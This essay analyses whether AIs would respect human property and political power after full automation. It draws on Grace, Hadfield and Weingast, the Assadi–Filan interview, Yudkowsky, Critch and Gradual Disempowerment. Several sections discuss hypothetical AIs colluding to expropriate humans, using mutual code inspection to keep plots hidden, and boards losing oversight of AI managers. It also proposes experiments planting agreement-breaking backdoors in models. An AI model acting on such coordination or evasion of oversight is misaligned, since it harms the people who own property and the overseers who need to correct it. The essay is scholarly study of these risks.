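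The dispute about wages is easier to test than the dispute about war. Comparative advantage predicts that people will find some work even where AI does most of it, so employment figures alone don't show whether they can live on their earnings. A better measure is how much housing, food and energy an hour's pay buys. Salib and Goldstein point out that when some industries become much more efficient, spending can shift towards those that still need people, as happened when farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy. Salib and Goldstein's hopes for trade become more plausible if pay for the remaining human work rises as AI takes over the tasks around it. If that pay falls while AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity, people are moving towards the position of Yudkowsky's horses.

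Human employers pay today's wages under human law, so even very good wage figures would show only that people still had something worth buying, not that a powerful AI would rather trade for it than take it.

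## Whether AIs would protect owners who no longer produce anything

If AIs eventually did every job so cheaply that nobody could live on wages, people would depend on what they own, such as land, shares and savings. An AI that robbed one of these owners would gain the property without giving up any future work from the owner. These owners, the retirees Hanson describes, would be safe only if other AIs had a reason to stop the theft.

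Katja Grace had doubted that law could restrain far more powerful AIs. She changed her mind somewhat after noticing that the argument for expecting AIs to rob people is based on one powerful AI dealing with one person. Many AIs might behave differently because they also have to deal with one another.

### Law as mutual protection

Grace starts with a group in which no member is stronger than all the others combined. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. The fighting harms everyone to some degree, so the group would be better off if it stopped, but whichever coalition is strongest at the time gains by continuing. Law can end the fighting if nearly everyone commits in advance to side with the victim of any attack. A strong party that robs a weak one then faces an even stronger majority.

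That majority, measured by power rather than numbers, could still agree to abandon one weak group. Grace gives two reasons why this rarely happens, and neither depends on anyone caring about the victims.

The first is that defecting is dangerous unless a majority moves at once. A plotter has to win over those who hold most of the power in society before anyone raises the alarm. Those who hear of the plot risk punishment even for keeping quiet, so they have reason to report it. The more people the plotter recruits, the more likely someone is to do so.

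The second is precedent risk. Once a majority has robbed one minority, everyone has more reason to expect others to join the next attempt, so joining becomes safer. The remaining owners are now a smaller group that has done this before. Some may be confident of staying on the winning side, but those who are not will be hard to recruit for the first robbery.

Human societies may also depend on feelings that AIs would lack. Grace suspects that most people would refuse to rob a powerless minority even if they could do so safely, so the safety of the elderly or the left-handed is poor evidence that the law is what protects them. Sociopaths mostly leave others alone when they live among people with ordinary sympathies, but they might behave differently in a society made up only of sociopaths. Conformity could help or hurt owners, because it slows the first changes of loyalty but may speed up later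 ones.

Grace looked for a better test in groups that many people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression was that these groups often fare terribly but still do much better than they would without law. She had not studied the question closely.

### Whose help the law needs

Political scientists have studied similar problems with formal models. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the policing of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits on their power when doing so is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens who differ from one another can act together.

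*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) shows how such coordination could work without police. In its model, a seller supplies two buyers who pay in advance, and the seller can sometimes cheat one of them. Suppose the price is 100, an honest delivery costs the seller 60, and next year's profit counts almost as much as this year's. Cheating saves the seller 60. If only the cheated buyer refuses to buy next time, the seller loses a profit of 40 and still gains by cheating. If both buyers refuse, the seller loses 80 and is better off being honest.

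The buyer who was not cheated has to give up a good purchase to join the boycott. But if that buyer keeps buying, the other will conclude that the shared rule no longer has support and will stop boycotting too. The seller could then cheat either of them. Each buyer therefore punishes wrongs against the other out of self-interest, as long as both can consult a public and stable rule about what counts as cheating. In a later review, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) stress that this account does not assume that people are inclined to obey rules. They also cite experiments in which people pay to punish bad behaviour even when they gain nothing, so feelings may also help enforce real human law.

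In Hadfield and Weingast's 2011 model, a rule can work without protecting everyone, which is a reason for caution about the institutional view. They consider adding a third buyer. If two buyers are still enough to deter the seller, the rule need not protect the third, who might be a peasant while the other two belong to an elite. The rule must cover the peasant only if the others sometimes need the peasant's help, for example because chance decides which two buyers the seller can deal with next.

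People who produce nothing and cannot punish anyone are in the peasant's position. AIs could have excellent law among themselves and permanently leave people out of it. However, the model does not settle what happens when a rule stops protecting the peasant. When one elite buyer ignores a wrong against the peasant, the other has to guess whether the rule now protects only the elite or is collapsing. That doubt creates precedent risk, and it arises only if the law protected the weak party to begin with.

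### Every AI expects to be outdated

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* develops precedent risk into a fuller argument. Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property so that they come to depend on the existing legal order. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he does not assume that AIs will want to buy human labour, and he expects people to live entirely on what they own.

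In Filan's February 2026 interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi imagined several grades of AI, each more capable than the last. The lowest grade still does useful work, but it knows that better AIs will one day replace it. It will then live on its savings, as people in this scenario already do. If AIs have by then established that the strong may take property from those who no longer produce anything, its property will be taken next. Assadi thinks nearly every generation of AI will be able to foresee this, so none of them will want to set that precedent.

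Assadi illustrates the fear with Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to remove Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. Seizing that wealth would yield about $3,000 for each of the roughly 340 million other Americans. Assadi accepts that affection for Alaskans explains some of the restraint, but he thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less.

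His historical example is war communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized Russia's industry and requisitioned its harvests between 1918 and 1921. By the figures he gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the damage the seizures caused. The Bolsheviks also took farms and factories from people who were running them, whereas taking property from owners who do no work would not directly stop any production. It would do harm only by frightening others.

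Assadi has better support for his claim that property does not depend on an inborn human feeling. He notes that hunter-gatherers make a skilled hunter share the kill, and may mock, shun or eventually murder one who refuses. Modern property law must therefore rest on something else, which AIs might share. But these bands kept order for a very long time while routinely taking from their most successful members, so a group can coordinate on rules that give an owner little protection.

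### Filan's objections

Filan thought the reasons for protecting Alaskans' property mostly don't apply to owners who produce nothing. Alaskans would fight back, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their position. But AIs could decide to take property only from those who do no useful work, and everyone who still worked would feel safe. Assadi replied that every AI will eventually become useless too.

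That answer depends on continued progress. Assadi himself raised the possibility that constant upgrades would keep an old AI from ever becoming obsolete, and asked why people could not be upgraded too. Filan replied that engineers can design an AI to be easy to improve, but the brain did not evolve that way. He also suggested that AI design might reach a physical limit. Assadi thought the limit was far off, and that changing fashions and forms of business could make even a technically perfect AI obsolete.

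Filan then imagined a top grade of AI that would never be outdated and did 60% of all work, while weaker AIs did the rest. The top grade would have no reason to fear being next. Assadi replied that it might still fear a general strike, since the weaker AIs would see the danger to themselves and refuse to work for the same pay. But the top grade could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of itself on their computers, an advantage no human conqueror has had. Assadi answered that AIs facing seizure could wreck their own computers, and that small, cheap AIs might always be best for simple jobs, in which case the conquerors would just end up rebuilding them.

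The general strike protects humans less than the fear of being next does. It works only if the top grade needs the others' work, and it makes human safety depend on how well the weaker AIs can bargain. If they could not hold out for long, or could not damage their own hardware, the threat would do little to deter the top grade.

### How much a precedent might cost

Simple arithmetic shows how large the fear would have to be. Let h be people's share of all wealth. Let d be the loss from the disruption that expropriation causes, as a percentage of the coalition's wealth. Let r be the extra chance per year, because of the precedent, that coalition members later lose everything themselves, and let T be the number of years they care about. If the coalition owns nearly everything that people do not, taking people's property pays when

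h > d + (r × T)

The calculation ignores discounting and treats small risks as if they simply add up.

| People's share (h) | Disruption (d) | Added risk per year (r) | Total cost over 20 years | Does expropriation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.10 points | 2.2% | No |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.02 points | 0.6% | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.02 points | 0.6% | No |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.10 points | 2.2% | Yes |

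With a 1% share, the law holds if the added risk is above 0.04 percentage points a year, or one chance in 2,500. Nobody could measure a risk that small in advance, so the AIs' decision would depend on what they believed about one another. The law might therefore hold or fail even if the underlying facts stayed the same.

A small human share is safer than a large one because AIs would gain less by seizing it, while the seizure may set almost the same precedent. This supports Hanson's expectation that future people would keep a tiny fraction of a vast total. It also suggests that the transition is dangerous, because people own nearly everything now. Assadi expects AIs to acquire most property gradually through wages and investment. If they become able to seize the rest while people still hold 10% or 50%, the risk of setting a precedent would have to be far larger to deter them than it would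 for a tiny share.

The result also depends on how many years ahead an AI cares about. An AI that cares about only the next two years faces a loss of 0.4% even at the higher risk in the table, so it would gain by taking a 1% share. Assadi's argument therefore depends on AIs keeping their savings after they stop working and caring what happens to those savings. An AI that its owners delete when a better one arrives has no later savings of its own to protect, unless it has a goal that outlives it, such as having a fund go on buying paperclips.

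Each AI gains more if fewer of them share what they take. A bare majority that owned 51% of all wealth would increase its wealth by almost 2% if it took people's 1%. This is slightly less than the 2.2% cost in the first row, but a slightly lower estimate of the risk would make the gain larger than the cost.

The calculation also assumes that a majority deliberately chooses to expropriate, whereas Filan worried about a chain reaction. He supposed that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of attempting some expropriation even though it was unwise, and that an attempt would give the others less reason to hold back. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one tries is about 39%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning", but he thought the other AIs might police such attempts to protect the system.

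### The line between people and AIs

Yudkowsky briefly made the opposite case in December 2008, in a comment under Hanson's post "Are AIs Homo Economicus?". Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's claim that an economy of truly selfish humans would fall apart or spend vastly more on policing. He wrote that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that the extra policing would be modest. He suspected this disagreement was why Yudkowsky feared even a shared takeoff.

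Yudkowsky said Hanson had misread his remark, which was about humans with limited attention. An AI, he said, could watch all its investments at once and inspect the source code of its advisers. He feared a shared takeoff because he thought AIs would have no trouble "coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems" (Hanson and Yudkowsky). Hanson's reply discussed innovation but did not address this fear.

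By this point Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that AIs would be good at keeping agreements among themselves. Hanson took this to mean that law would survive, but Yudkowsky concluded that it would not protect people, because AIs that can reliably trust one another have less need to treat human property as a test of whether agreements hold.

The division between people and AIs would also help AIs exclude people, because it would be a Schelling point, an obvious point on which parties can settle without discussion. Grace thought a clear division in society would weaken both of her reasons for expecting law to last. A plotter could count on support from their own side without asking for it. And once the strong had robbed everyone on the other side, they would have a natural place to stop, so the rest of their own side would have less reason to fear being robbed next.

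The rule "take only from humans" is a more serious problem for Assadi than Filan's suggestion of stripping the useless, because an AI may become useless itself but will never become a biological human. If AIs share this rule and trust one another to keep it, r in the calculation falls close to zero, and only the cost of disruption protects people.

Assadi answers that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that wars rarely aim at extermination. He adds that mixed groups of people and AIs could form along many other lines. He thinks denying AIs rights would make the division between humans and AIs stand out, and he points to slave revolts such as the one in Haiti, whose first emperor ordered the killing of the French there in 1804. Grace had likewise hoped for a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations, and warned against separate laws for each group. The American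 states that rule out legal personhood for AI have made the kind of legal division that she and Assadi want to avoid.

Blurring the line between people and AIs would help while they work in the same firms and own shares in the same companies. It is harder to see how the line would stay blurred after people stopped working, unless many had merged with machines or become emulations. Those who declined would then be an even smaller and more distinct group.

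### Agreements that AIs can check

*If Anyone Builds It* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) gives reasons to expect AIs to respect one another's property but not people's. It argues that an AI could take people's property without other AIs seeing it as a thief and refusing to deal with it, just as nobody distrusts a farmer for taking eggs from a hen. AIs might confirm that they are safe from each other by inspecting each other's minds, or redesign themselves to be easier to inspect. They might also jointly build another AI that they all trust to represent their interests.

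People could not join such arrangements on equal terms, because they probably could not design a trustworthy mind themselves or tell a sound proposal from one written to cheat them.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs can cooperate by inspecting each other, in what he called a program equilibrium. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's code. Each cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise defects. Neither designer gains by substituting a program that cheats, because the other program would detect the difference and defect too. The players can therefore cooperate without a court, future dealings, or any concern for each other.

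AIs that could do this reliably would avoid both dangers Grace describes. Before revealing a plot, a plotter could check whether a potential ally would report it, and coalition members could verify that none of them would rob another AI afterwards.

Assadi doubts that AIs could coordinate so reliably. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so sharing their weights would not reveal what they will do the way reading a short program does. He accepts that jointly built enforcers, which he calls treaty bots, are an intriguing idea, but one party might hide a flaw in the design that a less sophisticated party might miss. He expects AIs to coordinate better than people do now, but he doesn't think they could remove every doubt.

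Assadi's AIs mainly fear their successors, and today's AIs can inspect one another but not a system that nobody has built yet. To remove precedent risk, they would also have to bind every later generation to a rule that protects old AIs but not old humans. A jointly built enforcer might do that if it stayed in control permanently, but it would then be close to Bostrom's singleton, and the assumption of many independent powers would no longer hold.

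Inspection could also strengthen the law, since AIs that wanted to preserve it could look for plots in the same way. This would help people if the rule being checked already covered human property. Assadi told Filan that the risk of something like extinction or human slavery might be 5–10% if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they did not. He thought the remaining danger came mainly from a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that outgrew the rest of the economy and no longer depended on it.

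### Animals and the ice-cream seller

Human law gives animals no property. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that whatever protection they have comes from people's own values and tastes, as with pets. Dodos had no claim that sailors felt bound to respect. If AIs see people the way people see hens, a legal order among AIs would be no reason to expect them to treat people better than people treat animals.

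Assadi replies that people cannot make a deal with an ant because the ant understands neither the offer nor the idea of trade. If ants could follow instructions, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. People do understand property and contracts, and he expects this to be enough. An ice cream seller on a beach does not understand how Amazon organises its business, yet Amazon does not take the seller's stock.

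Filan thought AIs might develop a new way of coordinating that is as far beyond people as trade is beyond ants. He argued that it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already discovered every important method. Assadi answered that some AIs would probably lack the new method too, and would not want the others to take the property of those without it. The example of the ice-cream seller is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a state far stronger than Amazon protects him, and its voters include many people like him.

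Filan also tested the idea of precedent risk against how people treat animals. People who expect more powerful AIs could treat pigs well in the hope of setting a good example, but most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi replied that animals do not follow any rule against killing, so people have nothing to reciprocate. He also said that hardly anyone had thought about powerful AIs until recently, and that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again. The example is only weak evidence against his theory, because one person's diet will have almost no effect on what AIs later do.

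The larger difference is that animals have never been owners. Taking an egg breaks no established rule, so it gives nobody a reason to fear for their own property. Infants and people with severe dementia are a closer comparison. They can't bargain or punish anyone, yet they still own property through guardians. Precedent risk may help explain this, since any adult might develop dementia. But families also love these people, and it is hard to know how long the guardians' duties would last without that love.

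### Owners whom stronger powers stripped or spared

Assadi thinks writers on AI risk exaggerate how often a stronger society takes everything from a weaker one. He finds Tasmania the closest case to what they fear. By his account, rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many of its tools and skills, though scholars dispute how many. British settlers who arrived in the nineteenth century killed most of the Tasmanians in scattered fighting, and the colony moved the survivors to a smaller island, where many died. Descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters are still alive.

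Assadi stresses that the two societies had no shared legal system and that the Tasmanians had no central authority with which the settlers could negotiate. The case suggests that a sudden meeting between separate societies is especially dangerous. As Filan observed, the gap in ability between AIs and people may eventually become as large as the one between the settlers and the Tasmanians. Assadi is hopeful because he expects AIs and people to have shared a property system for a long time by then.

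The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi because they had treaties with the United States. President Thomas Jefferson's policy was to encourage them to take up modern farming, which needed much less land, and then acquire the land they no longer needed in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". The Cherokees took up modern farming and formed a government similar to the American one. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour against the state of Georgia. The United States expelled them anyway, under President Andrew Jackson's policy.

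Assadi considers the expulsion irrational as well as unjust, since other tribes learned not to trust American promises and the wars against them became more costly. That cost counts as disruption in the calculation above. The white Americans who took the land had little reason to fear that they would be next, and their own titles remained secure. As Grace feared might happen, a clear line between groups kept the precedent from extending to them.

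Some Indian royal houses fared better. The British could have confiscated their estates, but several families, including the rulers of Hyderabad, kept their lands and titles throughout British rule, despite being a weak minority with a great deal of property. However, they were still useful to the British, because local rulers made the country cheaper to govern. Hyderabad's rulers lost their position in 1948, soon after the British left. Independent India promised its former princes annual payments, and in 1971 it abolished those payments by constitutional amendment without causing a general collapse of property rights.

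Usefulness also explains another of Assadi's examples. The Mongols are said to have planned to kill the Chinese and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, pointed out that they could tax living farmers. There are many historical cases of conquerors sparing people who could still work, pay or govern, but very few of them sparing owners who were useless, unloved and easy to tell apart from everyone else. Those rare cases are the most relevant to people's position among AIs.

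### What experiments with AI agents could show

Researchers could study part of the question by giving several hundred AI agents property in a simulated economy. One group would own a small share of the wealth and produce nothing, and a majority could vote at any time to divide that share among themselves. The experimenters would then change one condition at a time:

- whether stronger agents will arrive later and make the present ones obsolete
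- whether the idle owners carry an obvious label that no other agent could ever have
- whether the idle owners held property from the start or were always outside the rules
- whether agents can read one another's instructions or code before they vote

If Assadi is right, agents will protect the idle owners more often when they expect to become outdated themselves. If Yudkowsky is right, that protection will disappear once agents can inspect each other and the label is clear. The researchers could also estimate r directly, which neither side has measured, by counting how often a second group became a victim after each expropriation.

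Today's language models learned from human writing, so they may spare a weak minority because they imitate human sympathy or fairness. Researchers could test this by comparing them with agents trained only to increase their own holdings. They would also need to mix models from different companies, since copies of one model might cooperate for reasons that don't apply between different models.

A simpler experiment would test inspection on its own. Researchers could train some models to break an agreement under rare conditions, then ask other models to identify the rule-breakers by examining their weights. If the inspectors usually failed, AIs would still have to judge one another partly by past conduct, and an AI would risk its reputation by robbing people. If the inspectors usually succeeded, that would remove much of the support for the institutional view's claim that AIs would protect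 people who have nothing to offer them.

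## Whether people can lose out while the law is kept

Even if AIs protect owners who no longer produce anything, and nobody ever seizes anyone's property, Hanson's premise that a small share is enough could still fail. People might keep everything they owned but no longer be able to use it to buy food, land or a say in government.

### A shrinking share of a growing total

Suppose people and AI-run entities each hold half of all wealth and earn 30% a year on it. At the end of each year, people spend 5% of what they have, while the AI-run entities spend nothing. People's wealth grows by a factor of 1.30 × 0.95, or 1.235, a year, and the AI-run entities' wealth grows by a factor of 1.30. After 50 years, people's share has fallen from 50% to about 7%, but their wealth has grown about 38,000-fold.

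This is close to what Hanson predicted for his "ancients", who would live comfortably on a tiny fraction of a vast total. The share falls only because one group spends and the other does not. The rate of return does not affect the share, but it determines whether people become richer.

| Yearly return for everyone | People's share after 50 years | People's wealth multiplies by | AI-run entities' wealth multiplies by |
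|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 0.88 | 11 |
| 10% | 7% | 9 | 117 |
| 30% | 7% | 38,000 | 498,000 |

People also have to earn the same return as everyone else. If they earned 5% while the AI-run entities earned 30%, their share after 50 years would be about 0.0002%, and they would be slightly poorer than when they started. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes something like this as a "dual human–TAI economy", where TAI is AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The AIs respect human ownership of machines and buildings, and both sides keep accumulating them. But the human economy stays fairly stagnant while the AI economy booms, and the human share gradually vanishes.

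AIs can build up wealth of their own only if the law lets them own property or if companies stop answering to their human shareholders. As long as people own an AI-run company, its profits belong to them. Salib, Goldstein and Assadi's proposals to let AIs own property would therefore allow wealth to drift from people to AIs, even if they also gave AIs a reason to keep the peace.

Wealth gaps between human owners could widen in the same way. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that full automation would eventually leave nearly everything to whoever started rich, saved most and invested for the long run. Today, accumulating machines makes workers scarcer relative to machines, which raises wages and lowers the return on further machines. This check on inequality disappears once robots can do the work.

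### Land, empty accounts and taxes

A 38,000-fold gain buys 38,000 times as much only if prices stay the same. Manufactured goods may get cheaper, but nobody can make much more land. In the 30% example, total wealth grows about 268,000-fold. If land keeps a constant share of all income, its price rises about as much, and people's wealth then buys only a seventh of the land it bought at the start. How much people can buy of anything in fixed supply depends on their share of total wealth, not on the amount they own.

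Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, with few signs that this share is rising. They think it could stay low for a long time, then approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. People who already own land are protected as long as they don't have to sell it, but those who rent, or who buy food grown on other people's land, are at risk much sooner. Better technology could ease the problem by letting people grow food on less land, though this would probably take more energy.

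The example also treats people as one owner. According to Trammell and Patel, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they would gain nothing if existing wealth grew 38,000-fold. In 2022, 42% held no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots, so its value could fall far behind that of the companies that do.

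A modest tax would stop the drift. If people hold a share x of all wealth, a yearly tax of 5% × x on the rest, paid to people, keeps their share constant. The rate is 2.5% when people hold half and about 0.36% when they hold 7%. Whether a small share stays large enough therefore depends mostly on whether governments would still want to collect such a tax for people.

### Why states and markets have served people

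*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments might stop wanting to serve people. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even where they have no vote. This second influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

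A company has to offer wages that workers will accept and products that customers will buy. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas spread only if people repeat them, so a culture that destroyed its members would have trouble lasting. If AIs did the work, paid the taxes, staffed the army and wrote most of what anyone read, companies, governments and cultures would all become less dependent on people at the same time. People could keep the right to vote, and elections could continue, while the government got most of its revenue and force from AIs.

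Kulveit and colleagues add that each system can weaken the others. Companies that earn most of the money can pay for campaigns and lobbying, and the resulting laws can help them earn more. Media produced largely by AIs can persuade voters that this is progress. People therefore can't always rely on one system to make up for another, which is the usual answer to a worry about any one of them. They may expect the state to redistribute income if wages collapse, for example, but the same change may already have made the state less responsive.

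They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people grow richer but influence less and less of what happens, as in the 38,000-fold example. In the absolute kind, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Hanson could calmly accept the relative kind, but people who have lost their political influence will find it hard to prevent the absolute kind.

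In an interview about this scenario, Robert Wiblin's guest compared people to kings who once had absolute power and ended as figureheads with little of the surplus. He did not think people were certain to end up the same way, since keeping them alive may be very cheap. The comparison fits in that a king could keep his palaces and title while losing power. But many former royal families have lived well for generations after losing theirs.

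*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a sharper objection by asking why, if AIs do what their owners want, the few dozen people who control the leading companies and governments would compete so hard that they lost power too. On this view, the scenario ends with a small group of people in power, unless the AIs have goals of their own. That would still be a disaster for most people, but a human oligarchy would have caused it. Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Voters who were losing their jobs would have strong reasons to interrupt it, and at that stage they probably still could.

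### The comparison with oil states

Governments funded by oil or minerals offer some evidence of what happens when a state does not need its people's work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, compare them with the states and companies that will own advanced AI. A state funded by taxes on wages gains by educating its citizens, building roads and running honest courts. A state funded by oil can neglect all of these and still pay its soldiers. Drago and Laine expect AI to create the same incentive across the whole economy, and more strongly, because AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out, and because oil wells still need some workers.

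The Democratic Republic of the Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway has used its oil money to build a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to the strong democracy and competent civil service it had before it found oil. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *The intelligence curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this.

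Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both were very poor around 1970, and each then had a single autocrat in power for decades. Between 1995 and 2014 each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person. Deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine cite, argue that such differences arise because rulers who feared an uprising used welfare to prevent it.

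Statistical studies disagree about whether there is a general resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared countries with their own past over long periods and did not find that oil and minerals generally made governments less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the damage began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the harm comes from revenue that rulers control directly, so it would matter a great deal whether AI profits went to a government, a few firms or millions of shareholders.

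This record supports a weaker claim than Drago and Laine's. Rulers whose income doesn't depend on their citizens can neglect them, but don't have to. Established democracies have usually done better after finding oil, and most of the world's AI computing power is in an established democracy. But Oman's route is less reassuring about AI because, as Drago and Laine point out, rulers with robot soldiers and near-total surveillance would have much less reason to fear a revolt.

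### Harm that no single firm intends

Competition among firms could also push people aside, even if no ruler neglects them. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story about software that manages companies. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated firms, in mining, construction and manufacturing, begin to trade mainly with one another, and within a few years they retire their human staff on generous terms. They sell people plenty of cheap goods. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. Eventually the firms use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

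Much of this happens within the law. The staff receive their pensions, and an antitrust court that considers only whether consumers are paying too much finds no offence. Property law also protects only what somebody owns, and nobody owns the air, so a person could keep all their shares and land and still be unable to breathe. Preventing that would take environmental law, which depends on a legislature that can still act against the firms.

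In one of Critch's versions, governments demand detailed reports from the firms and their banks, but countries with looser rules attract the business and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, fixing a single AI or firm might change nothing, because another would take its place under competition. His remedies include giving AIs strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure.

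The story depends more on the AIs' goals than it first appears to. Critch says the firms' true objectives are opaque products of training, and a manager that really served its shareholders would warn them that they were about to run out of oxygen. When readers raised this, he answered that boards would gradually stop reviewing their AI managers' decisions, because reviews slowed the company down and rivals had stopped holding them. Each board would prefer that all of them kept the reviews. Oversight could plausibly erode this way, but that explains the early loss of control better than the later extinction. Owners facing a common disaster would have strong reason to agree on a limit, and capable AIs could help them negotiate and enforce it.

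### Protecting a share before it shrinks

Owners can do a lot to protect themselves while they are still rich, though none of these measures helps people who start with nothing. Owners can buy insurance against losing work, as Hanson proposed, and land or energy before others bid up the price. According to Trammell and Patel, the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Owners can also spend less. If people in the 30% example spent 1% of their wealth a year rather than 5%, they would hold 38% of the total after 50 years, though for about the first 40 years they would spend less each year than under the 5% rule.

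States could hold shares for their citizens. Growiec and colleagues survey plans for "universal basic capital", which would give every citizen a claim to part of the income from capital. In one plan, large firms would transfer some of their shares to a public fund that pays everyone equally. Citizens could not sell their claims, because if they could, some would soon have none. Growiec and colleagues also consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone funded by taxes on capital.

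In a simple account of production, output needs both physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. Once AI can do all of it cheaply, chips and robots become the scarce part, and nearly all income goes to their owners. A tax on the use of AI models might work well at first, but by then it would raise very little relative to the economy. Revenue from a tax on chips, robots and other capital would grow with the economy. With a high enough tax, basic income could spread income as evenly as shared ownership does, but the original owners would keep the capital and have reason to hide it or lobby for smaller payments.

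A simulation gives some support to targeting ownership directly. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), taxes on wealth cut the Gini coefficient of wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. An income tax that paid for a basic income barely changed the coefficient. The model allows for tax avoidance and for capital moving abroad, but its results hold only under its own assumptions about how the economy balances. The results also concern wealth ownership, so they don't contradict the finding that basic income makes incomes more equal.

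Capital flight may be the hardest practical problem. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, who puts all new investment in one after the other raises its tax. At a return of 5%, the low-tax country holds twice as much of the investor's capital after roughly a decade, and by the same reasoning this takes about a year and a half at 30%. Land cannot leave, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than they earn, which is now about 5% of income. Trammell and Patel therefore think only a progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, could contain inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates that claim from their forecast that labour's share of income will fall to zero. This is useful because one can accept the forecast and still prefer public shareholding to a tax.

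Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people faithfully and keep up with faster competitors. Such a delegate could read a 10,000-page bill overnight and tell its client which clause threatened her pension. Delegates like this would make dispersed owners much harder to outmanoeuvre. But a delegate can't give political influence to someone the state has no need to please, and delegates working for richer clients would have more to spend.

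### Rules that hold and rules that change

Much of this argument can be read as supporting the institutional view. In the examples above, tax rates, rules on who may own shares, and environmental law determine whether people live comfortably or are ruined, even when the AIs' goals stay the same. Hanson's emphasis on setting up institutions early also fits the evidence from Norway.

Legislatures change rules lawfully all the time. Hanson relied on AIs' need for stable property and contracts among themselves, but that need gives them no reason to keep a wealth tax, a clean river or a vote that counts. These protect people mostly because people can insist on them. So the premise that a small share is enough holds only if everyone has one, it includes a claim on land and energy, and people have enough political power to defend the public rules that property law leaves out.

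Trammell and Patel think democracy could outlast the need for human labour. They argue that people can have power because they can do serious damage, not only because they are useful, and that societies could deliberately keep enough of that power widely spread. They also expect redistribution to be easier in one respect, because governments would no longer have to reward hard work. Both points are reasonable, but they apply only "as long as democracy lasts". Spreading the power to do damage would also make terrorism easier, so it is an unattractive thing for a democracy to depend on.

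### Trends worth watching

Labour's share of income is the obvious figure to follow, but an early fall would be weak evidence of full automation. Growiec and colleagues expect inequality to rise at first even if AI remains a tool or can do only some essential tasks. In those cases, they expect it to fall later, as the work that still needs people becomes scarce and well paid. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. A long rise well beyond that range, with no recovery in wages for the remaining human jobs, would suggest full automation. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, also suggests tracking how close capital is to reproducing itself without human labour.

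Ownership figures would show whether people share in the returns. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors mostly cannot buy into such firms. If that rise continued while the fastest-growing AI companies stayed private, ordinary savers would move towards the case where they earn 5% and others earn 30%. Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to track AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital.

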